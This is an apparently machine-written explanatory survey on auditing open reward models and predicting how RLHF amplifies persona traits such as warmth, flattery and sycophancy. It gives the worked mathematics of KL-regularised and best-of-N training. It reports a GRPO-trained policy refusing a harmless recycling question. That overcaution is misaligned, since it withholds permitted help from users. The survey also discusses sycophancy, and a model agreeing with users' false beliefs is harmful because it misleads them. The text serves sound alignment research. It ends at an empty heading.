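# Auditing Open Reward Models to Explain the Personas of the Policies They Train

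## Reward models, policies and what it takes to explain a persona

A chatbot begins as a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Its developers then train it further so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or AI systems in their place, compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give high scores to the kind of reply they choose. The chatbot, which researchers call the policy, then learns to write replies that score well.

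Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this training as largely about style, and gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress before giving similar advice. If a reward model regularly scores the warm reply higher, training pushes the policy toward warmth on this prompt and probably on others like it. The policy's persona is a stable pattern of such traits across many prompts.

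Some reward models are public, so anyone can download one and audit it by measuring which replies it favours, without training a policy. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, argue that reward models deserve study in their own right because they are the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems. An audit may measure a reward model's preferences without predicting the persona of a policy trained with it, and may predict that persona without explaining it.

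### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each containing a prompt $x$, a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$. The model usually starts as a copy of an existing chatbot. Developers replace the chatbot's final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this with two public chatbots, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, and trained each for two passes over about 80,000 pairs.

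Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers the first reply to the second. Suppose the warm reply to the nervous speaker scores 2.0 and the blunt one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of judges would choose the warm reply. The training loss is $-\ln P$ for the choice the judge made, which is 0.31 for the warm reply and 1.31 for the blunt one. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the network's weights, and over many pairs the scores move toward values that predict the judges' choices.

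The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a single score can't be interpreted by itself. Audits therefore compare the scores of different replies. They often summarize the comparison with the reward gap, which is the average score of replies with a trait minus the average score of replies without it.

A preference can enter this way without anyone intending it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one reply in a pair used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information would match that rate by scoring lists higher by $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64. The study attributes these choices to human annotators, but most of the labels in the Skywork data came from another reward model.

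### Training a policy against the score

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many batches.

The training code also runs a frozen copy of the starting policy. For each reply, it compares the probabilities that the current policy and the frozen copy assign, and penalises the current policy for moving away from the copy. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so without the penalty the policy can end up producing replies that score well but read badly. A weaker penalty or a longer training run means more optimisation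 pressure. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty can be written exactly as a reweighted version of the starting policy.

Four procedures recur in the literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. It reinforces replies that beat the prediction and limits the size of each update.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the extra network. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each with the average of the group.
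- Best-of-N changes no weights at all. The policy writes N replies and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Researchers can still compute an implicit score by comparing the trained policy with its starting policy.

Deployed chatbots are often less tidy than this, since their developers may combine a reward model with other training signals or use none.

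### The open reward models

Audits repeatedly examine the same few model families. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight models that Skywork AI released after its first release. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, released reward models along with a benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents another family, ArmoRM.

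| Reward models | Base models | Training data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it | About 80,000 pairs | ArmoRM 73%, humans 17%, GPT-4 10% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 and Llama models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | 26 million pairs | Humans for a verified core; language models and earlier reward models for the rest |
| Ai2's RewardBench 2 models | Several, including Llama 3.1 Instruct at 8 and 70 billion parameters | Ai2's Tulu pairs, the Skywork pairs, or both | Mixed |
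| ArmoRM | Llama-3 8B | Eight sets of rated replies, then ten sets of pairs | Humans and language models |

Unlike the others, ArmoRM first predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, honesty, verbosity and code readability. A small gating network then weights the ratings according to the prompt, so that safety can dominate on a dangerous request and correctness on a mathematical one. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, chosen to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.

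The design also puts ArmoRM on its own numerical scale. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for inspecting reward models, reports typical score differences of 4 to 10 units within a pair for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. The scales probably differ because ArmoRM's training multiplied its scores by an adjustable factor, initially 100, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 0.05 is ordinary for ArmoRM but negligible for the Skywork model. Comparisons across models therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on units, such as how often the reply with the trait scores higher.

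These families are also not independent of each other. ArmoRM labelled most of the first Skywork dataset, that dataset was the starting point for the second, and Ai2 trained some of its models on Skywork pairs. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the leading benchmark shared a base model or had very similar training data. If five open reward models all favour lists, that is therefore much weaker evidence that human judges favour them than five independent results would be.

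Open reward models are also not the ones behind the best-known chatbots. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had yet openly released a reward model, and the ten they studied came from smaller developers who had built on Llama and Gemma models. An audit of a public reward model therefore gives direct evidence about policies trained against it, but only an analogy for commercial chatbots.

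The leading benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), contains prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected reply. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen reply higher. RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, and the reward model must usually pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

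None of the six domains measures persona. A reward model can score the factually correct reply highest every time and still score a warm correct reply far above or below a cool one. The ties domain comes closest because it penalises arbitrary preferences among equally valid answers, but those answers differ in content, not tone.

Benchmark scores also predict training results inconsistently. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. With PPO, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers did badly because their base model differed from the policy's. If accuracy carries over to policies this irregularly, there is little reason to assume that a preference for warmth will do so reliably.

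### Five traits, and one that resembles them

The sample replies below all answer the same invented message from a pupil who believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and wants to say so in a school talk. A plain reply would be, "No. The wall is too narrow to see from there."

| Trait | Meaning | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendliness and concern for the user | "No, but that's easy to fix, and I hope the talk goes well." |
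| Hedging | Wording that expresses uncertainty | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is no." |
| Verbosity | Extra words that add no information | "No. As regards the wall, it is the case that a person on the Moon would not, from that location, be able to see it." |
| Flattery | Praise of the user | "No, but what a brilliant question. You have a real scientist's mind." |
| Moral commentary | Unrequested ethical judgement, warning or advice | "No, and you have a duty not to mislead your classmates." |

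Sycophancy, unlike flattery, means agreeing with the user's view even when it is wrong. Here the sycophantic reply would be "Yes, you can use that," which contains no praise, while the flattering reply in the table corrects the mistake. The two often occur together, and the literature does not always separate them. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement, but their sample reply also calls the user's question insightful. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) test agreement alone in *One Bias After Another*. They add a suggested answer, sometimes a wrong one, to the user's message and check whether the reward model still scores the correct answer highest. A reward model could do well on this test and badly on the one from Bharadwaj and colleagues, so a result about "sycophancy" is hard to use without knowing which test produced it.

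The other traits also need to be distinguished from similar ones. A longer reply is not necessarily verbose, since it may contain more information. To isolate verbosity, Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the answer. Hedging differs from vagueness, which Bharadwaj and colleagues define as making many unspecific claims, because a vague reply can sound confident. Moral commentary differs from refusal, because a policy can decline a request without lecturing or lecture while complying in full. The safety questions in RewardBench 2 cover only whether the reply complies. Neither the Fein audit nor the Bharadwaj audit tests warmth or moral commentary.

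### What counts as an explanation

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model scores warm replies above neutral ones, and a policy trained against it turns out to be warm. The audit's prediction was right, but the warmth could still have come from elsewhere. Perhaps the starting policy was already warm. The training prompts might have come mostly from people in distress. Or the warm replies were also longer, and a preference for length did the work. A full explanation needs three findings:

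1. The reward model prefers the trait, meaning that it scores replies with the trait above otherwise similar replies without it.
2. The policy shows more of the trait after training than it did before.
3. A matched policy, trained against a reward without that preference, does not show the same increase.

"Matched" means both policies have the same starting point, prompts, algorithm, KL penalty and length of training, so that only the reward differs. The preference can account for only part of the change. If the share of warm replies rises from 20% to 60% in the main run and from 20% to 35% in the matched one, the preference accounts for about 25 of the 40 points, and something common to both runs accounts for the rest.

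A reward model may prefer warmth without making the policy warmer. The starting policy may almost never write warm replies for training to reinforce, the KL penalty may keep the policy close to its starting point, or the audit may have used replies quite unlike those the policy writes. If a policy becomes warmer under a reward model with no preference for warmth, the change must have another source, which auditing that reward model for warmth will not reveal.

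Most audits establish only that the reward model prefers the trait. Fein and colleagues say they did not examine how far policies pick up these biases during RLHF, and they note that the starting policy, algorithm and sampling method may also matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace preferences back to the training pairs, which helps explain the reward model but not yet any policy. Studies that begin with the policy tend to leave the reward model's role unclear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence that sycophancy grows during RLHF as mostly observational, and says it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or an interaction between them. Separating those causes requires the matched training run, which provides the most expensive of the three findings.

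## What the mathematics of reward training predicts

Theory can partly predict how a reward model will shape a policy's persona without an expensive matched training run. A short formula takes the starting policy's possible replies to a prompt, with the score of each, and gives the policy that perfect training would produce. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use this formula to work out when training makes a trait more common. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but their theorems about training apply equally to warmth, hedging or any other trait that a researcher can measure in a reply.

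### The ideal policy

For a single prompt $x$, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is the KL penalty, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows.

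Papers use $\beta$ in opposite senses. From here on, a larger $\beta$ means more pressure, as it does for Shapira and colleagues. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, instead multiplies the penalty by $\beta$, so its $\beta$ of 0.1 is a pressure of 10 here.

The best policy follows in four steps, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in more formal terms:

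1. Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one reply to another. At the best policy no such move helps, so a little extra probability must be worth the same amount, $c$, on every reply.
2. Differentiating the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives that worth, so $r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)=c$ for every reply $y$.
3. Rearranging gives $\ln\pi(y)=\ln\pi_0(y)+\beta r(y)+\text{constant}$.
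4. Taking exponentials, and dividing by a number $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues confirm that no other policy does as well as $\pi_\beta$. They rewrite the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match.

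The ideal policy thus multiplies the starting policy's probability for each reply by the exponential of that reply's reward. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also derived it years ago, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

In the earlier example of the nervous speaker, the warm reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 1.0. If the starting policy writes only these two replies, equally often, then at $\beta=1$ the ideal policy writes the warm one $e\approx2.72$ times as often as the blunt one, or 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same share of judges would choose the warm reply. At $\beta=3$, the ideal policy writes it 95% of the time. Strong pressure can therefore make the policy almost always write a reply that about three quarters of judges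 prefer.

### How far a trait moves

Let $g(x,y)$ measure a trait. It might be 1 for a warm reply and 0 for any other, or it might be a word count. The average of $g$ under the ideal policy is the starting policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ leaves the paper's first theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\;e^{\beta r}\right)$$

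A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The subscript means that this covariance is over the replies the starting policy writes to this prompt. The trait grows exactly when the replies that show more of it also tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$.

For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the theorem becomes simpler. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's replies that have the trait. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among them, and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Then

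$$p_\beta-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},\qquad Z=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$$

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose every reply with the trait scores 1 and every other reply scores 0, so the reward gap is +1. At $\beta=1$, $m_1=e$ and $m_0=1$. If 20% of replies have the trait before training, $Z$ is about 1.34 and training raises the share by $0.16\times1.72/1.34$, or about 20 points, to about 40%. If only 1% have it before training, the share rises to only 2.7%.

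| Starting share | After training at $\beta=1$ | At $\beta=3$ | At $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the replies have the trait and shrinks toward zero as that share nears 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues infer that a starting policy confident of its facts, and so almost never agreeing with a false belief, will show almost no increase in agreement. The table supports this only for modest pressure. At $\beta=5$, a trait that began in one reply in a hundred appears in most of them. In the formula, a trait is safe from amplification only if the starting policy never shows it.

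### Weak pressure and the reward gap

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change in the trait's share becomes

$$p_\beta-p\approx\beta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_1-\bar r_0\big)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average scores of replies with and without the trait. The bracket is the reward gap, which many audits report. For the 20% trait at $\beta=1$, this approximation predicts a rise of 16 points where the exact figure is 20. At $\beta=0.1$ both come to about 1.6.

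Another theorem shows that if the covariance between trait and score, averaged over a set of prompts, is positive, the trait increases at every pressure up to some limit. The theorem does not give the limit, so it guarantees the direction of change only for sufficiently weak training. In the paper's best-of-N experiments, though, the sign of the measured gap predicted the direction of change.

An auditor can still get the sign wrong by pooling rewards across prompts, so the comparison has to stay within each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the ideal policy unchanged, but it can change the pooled reward gap between replies with and without a trait. Suppose a reward model scores every reply to a distressed user low, warm or not, and the starting policy is warm mainly with distressed users. Warm replies then score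 lower on average across the whole dataset, although warmth makes no difference to the reward on any single prompt and training would not change how warm the policy is.

Prompts also count unequally, because of the factor $p(1-p)$, so warmth can fall overall even when the average gap is positive. For example, if 1% of replies to one prompt are warm and the gap is +1, while half the replies to another are warm and the gap is −0.5, the average gap is +0.25. With $\beta=1$ and constant scores within each group (warm replies and other replies), warmth rises from 1% to 2.7% on the first prompt but falls from 50% to 38% on the second. Its overall share drops from 25.5% to about 20%.

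### Why an edited pair can mislead

Many audits take a single reply, edit the trait in or out, and compare the two scores. This counterfactual pair isolates what the trait itself adds to the score. The formula, however, depends on the score gap between replies the starting policy naturally writes with the trait and those it writes without it. That gap can have the opposite sign from the effect the audit measures.

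Suppose that editing flattery into a reply adds 1 point to its score. The starting policy flatters in 20% of its replies, but those replies tend to be worse in other ways, which lowers their scores by 1.5 points on average. The natural gap is then −0.5. With constant scores within each group and $\beta=1$, training reduces flattery from 20% to about 13%. An auditor who saw only the edited pairs would expect it to rise to 40%. Training in this idealised sense changes how often whole replies occur, along with all their other features, rather than editing them.

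Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured both the natural gap and the effect estimated from rewritten replies on several leading open reward models. They call the natural gap the naive estimate because it mixes the effect of a trait with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. The naive estimates were much larger than those from rewritten replies for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. The researchers suggest the well-known bias toward long replies may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement.

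That criticism is fair if the aim is to describe the reward model. For predicting a policy, the naive gap is the right measure, provided it is calculated from that policy's own replies. If long replies score higher only because they contain more information, training will still make replies longer, even though the reward model doesn't reward length itself. Reber and colleagues used existing datasets, such as film reviews and rated chatbot replies, so their naive figures can't be used to predict any particular policy either. They acknowledge that it is unclear how their estimated effects carry over to a trained model's behaviour.

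### How rare replies can reverse the direction

The flattery example gave all flattering replies the same score. Real scores vary, and $e^{\beta r}$ puts more weight on the highest scores as $\beta$ grows. Suppose instead that three quarters of the flattering replies are careless and score −1, one quarter are careful and score +1, and all plain replies score 0. The average gap is still −0.5, and adding flattery to a plain reply still gains 1 point.

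| Pressure $\beta$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering replies | 20% | 18% | 19% | 33% | 56% | 90% |

Flattery dips at first, as the natural gap predicts, then returns to its starting level at about $\beta=1.1$ and climbs steeply. Careful flattering replies make up only 5% of the starting policy's replies, but they have the top scores, so strong pressure favours them most. Here the edited pair gives the wrong direction for the change in flattery under weak pressure but the right one under strong pressure.

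Shapira and colleagues prove that reversals can happen, using an example in the opposite direction. Replies with the trait always score 1, and the rest usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 1% of the rest score 3, for instance, a trait that starts at 20% rises to 36% at $\beta=1$ and falls to 6% at $\beta=3$. Under weak pressure, the trait gains because its replies usually score higher, but as pressure increases, the rare replies that score 3 outweigh that advantage.

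A result in their appendix helps explain this. At any pressure $\beta$, the trait changes with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the covariance between trait and score under the policy at that pressure. The starting policy's replies therefore matter most at the beginning. An audit of those replies becomes outdated as the pressure grows, because the policy's replies change.

Very high scores may also be mistakes by the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works as intended.

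An auditor can estimate the effect of strong pressure without training a policy, by sampling many replies from the starting policy, weighting each by $e^{\beta r}$, and measuring the weighted share that show the trait. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this method to study reply quality, with 8,192 replies per prompt. The method should work well for common traits under weak pressure. Under strong pressure, a handful of replies carry nearly all the weight, and a reply that occurs once in a hundred thousand attempts will probably be missing from a sample of that size.

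### Best-of-N and the scale of the scores

Best-of-N has a formula of its own. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher than $y$. A reply wins if all $N-1$ of the other draws score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. The change in the trait is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\;U^{N-1}\right)$$

If there are no ties, this describes the real procedure exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes what perfect training would do. In the example above of careful and careless flattery, with tiny random differences to break ties, flattery falls from 20% to 12% at $N=2$, then rises to 19% at $N=4$ and 56% at $N=16$. So best-of-N can also make a trait less common at small $N$ and more common at large $N$. Because $U$ is never more than 1, no reply can become more than $N$ times as likely, so a trait that starts at 1% cannot pass 4% when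 $N=4$.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its rank among the starting policy's replies, and proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves this rank unchanged. For example, if every score is multiplied by 3, the reward model picks the same winners and has the same benchmark accuracy.

The exponential formula depends on the scale of the scores, and tripling them has the same effect as tripling $\beta$. The trait that rose from 20% to 40% would instead rise from 20% to 83%. At $\beta=1$, a typical Skywork difference of 5 points multiplies the relative probability of two replies by about 148, while a typical ArmoRM difference of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.05. Predicting the size of a change from a reward gap therefore requires knowing the value of $\beta$ that the developer chose for that reward model.

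Stretching the reward scale unevenly can also change the policy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares a reply that would beat a reference reply 99% of the time with one that would beat it 99.9% of the time. People might barely notice the difference. But under the Bradley-Terry scores at $\beta=1$, training multiplies the relative probability of the slightly better reply by about 10. The paper proposes using $\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference reply. This preserves the ranking of replies to each prompt but cuts the factor to 1.01. For persona, this would mean that adding a warm flourish to an already excellent reply raises its reward very little.

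GRPO is an exception because it rescales the scores itself. It subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant therefore has no effect. In groups of two, only the order of the scores matters.

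Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, show that with very large groups, each fully optimised round of a simplified GRPO follows the exponential formula, with the rescaled score in place of the raw one. Vojnovic and Yun analyse the penalty that GRPO actually uses and find that the final policy has a different form but still favours higher-scoring replies. In both analyses, the effect of a score gap depends on its size relative to the overall spread of scores. If warmth is the only thing that affects the score and 20% of replies are warm, one round of the simplified version at $\beta=1$ raises the share of warm replies to 75%, whether they score 10 points higher than the others or 0.01. A small score advantage for warmth could therefore have a large effect on prompts where replies hardly differ in other ways, such as small talk.

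### How rater bias creates the gap

Training can amplify a reward gap, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the people who compare replies. They consider pairs of replies to prompts that contain a false belief, where one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. For each pair, they take the probability $P$ that raters choose the agreeing reply, convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, and average over the pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned from unlimited data, this average equals the reward gap for agreement.

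The gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 10%, perhaps because they are dangerous, each beat it only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, because a 1% win rate has log-odds of about −4.6, while a 60% win rate has log-odds of only about 0.4.

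Real choices will not fit the model perfectly, so another theorem limits how far the reward gap can fall below the average log-odds. The shortfall is at most $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices and all the probabilities involved lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the shortfall is at most about 0.22. The gap is then guaranteed to be positive if the raters' bias, measured in average log-odds, is larger than that.

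Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but they do not test this.

They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing reply on such prompts. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

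$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the simple example with a constant gap of 1, the penalty is also 1. In the example with careful and careless flattery, the same formula gives a penalty of 0 at $\beta=1$ and 0.54 at $\beta=3$. The right penalty therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to train, and it can't be calculated from the average gap alone.

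### What the ideal policy leaves out

The exponential formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training may stop well before it. Vojnovic and Yun mention that a popular training library gives the KL penalty a default weight of 0.04 for GRPO, which corresponds to $\beta=25$. At that value, a reward gap of one unit multiplies the relative probability of a trait by about 70 billion. With such settings, the length of the run probably limits the policy more than the penalty does.

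How quickly the policy changes in training depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across its replies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to most of the starting policy's replies, however accurate those scores are. The same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's replies and nearly identical scores to another's. Two policies could therefore have the same reward gap for warmth and still become warmer at different speeds.

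The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of every reply freely, but a neural network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses rewards that only mark a reply right or wrong, argues that in that case strong optimization pressure pushes the policy toward repeating a few valid replies. Such a policy might show a trait constantly or never, depending on which replies it repeats.

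For anyone studying persona, the formula's most serious omission is generalisation across prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) explains that the formula gives the best policy over all possible distributions, while in practice developers train one parametric model on a finite set of prompts. The formula treats each prompt separately, but in a real network the same weights produce the replies to every prompt, so a habit that earns reward on one kind of prompt can spread to another.

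Haldar and colleagues give a possible example. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on a safety dataset, using a learned reward model. The trained policy refused to help generate fake credit card numbers, as intended. It also refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint, saying it could not support anything that "violates human rights". They attribute such refusals to weaknesses in the reward model. For this to be the cause, the reward model would have to score refusals highly even on harmless questions. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to refuse dangerous prompts and generalised this to harmless ones. The exponential formula can explain the recycling refusal only if the reward model favoured refusing that particular question.

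## Scoring short answers: value words and opinion surveys

The exponential formula needs a score for every reply the policy might write, and there are too many long replies to list. But a reward model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an auditor can score every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian and colleagues call this exhaustive token search. It spares the auditor from guessing which answers will matter.

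### Every one-word answer to one question

The researchers gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine were in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four are based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, including emoji, code fragments and words in many languages.

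The table gives some of the extreme answers from two small models. The same developer trained both on the same preference data.

| Reward model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | LOVE (4.56), felicity (4.47), sonder (4.22), Wonder (4.19), HOPE (4.16) | Words for sexual violence (−9.6), Hitler (−9.6), murderers (−9.5) |
| Llama-based, 3 billion parameters | freedom (3.36), LOVE (3.25), LIFE (3.20), imagination (2.84), Opportunity (2.64) | .assertFalse (−11.4), homosexuals (−11.3), jihadists (−11.1) |

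The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to violence and slurs, while the Llama-based one gave its lowest mostly to broken code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern comes from training against harmful replies and the second from training for helpful ones. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers attribute this to such words appearing disproportionately in the rejected replies of the training data.

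Asking for the "best" thing produced a similar ranking. Asking for the "worst" thing did not fully reverse it, because some tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions. These evasive answers may be better evidence of persona than "love" is, since a policy could use them on a wide range of questions. They are not quite the same as hedging, because "it depends" can be a confident claim.

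A word's score partly tracks how common the word is, which has little to do with values. Common English words scored higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models on the "greatest" question and in all ten on the "best" question. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five models on the "greatest" question and two on the "best" question.

### How far the models agree

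The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. All ten models' token rankings were positively correlated, but some pairs of models agreed much more than others. Models with the same base model tended to have more similar rankings, and sharing a base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in similarity. A regression that also included leaderboard rank accounted for 80%, with rank contributing most.

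Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things taken from Wikipedia, such as bike lanes and sliced bread. They collected 1.8 million of these choices from about 12,500 users, then had the reward models score the same items as answers to a similar question. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a model and the users. This means that two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the users agreed on about 65%.

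Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM's top item was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about mathematics and the mind. The users ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The users were volunteers who could see pictures of the items, so their rankings are only a rough standard of human values. The differences among the models don't depend on that standard, though, and they make one reward model's top-ranked answers a poor guide to another's.

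### Longer answers

Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to score. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm other researchers designed to find text that breaks a chatbot's safety training. Their version starts from any string of tokens, uses the reward model's gradients to find swaps that might raise the score, keeps a good one and repeats.

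On the small Gemma-based model, a three-token answer of "LIFE" and some punctuation scored 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. A longer search ended in an ungrammatical string that included "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. Another search started from a statement that there is no objectively best thing and ended in a jumble that still called the matter subjective and scored 9.3. Searches for the lowest scores produced strings of code fragments, scoring as low as about −17.

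The themes resemble those of the one-word search, and "Cheers friend!" also has a friendly tone. But ordinary chatbots don't write strings like these, so the high scores would barely affect a policy under moderate pressure. The strings show what the reward model responds to, but in combinations that training is unlikely to reach.

### Agency and communion

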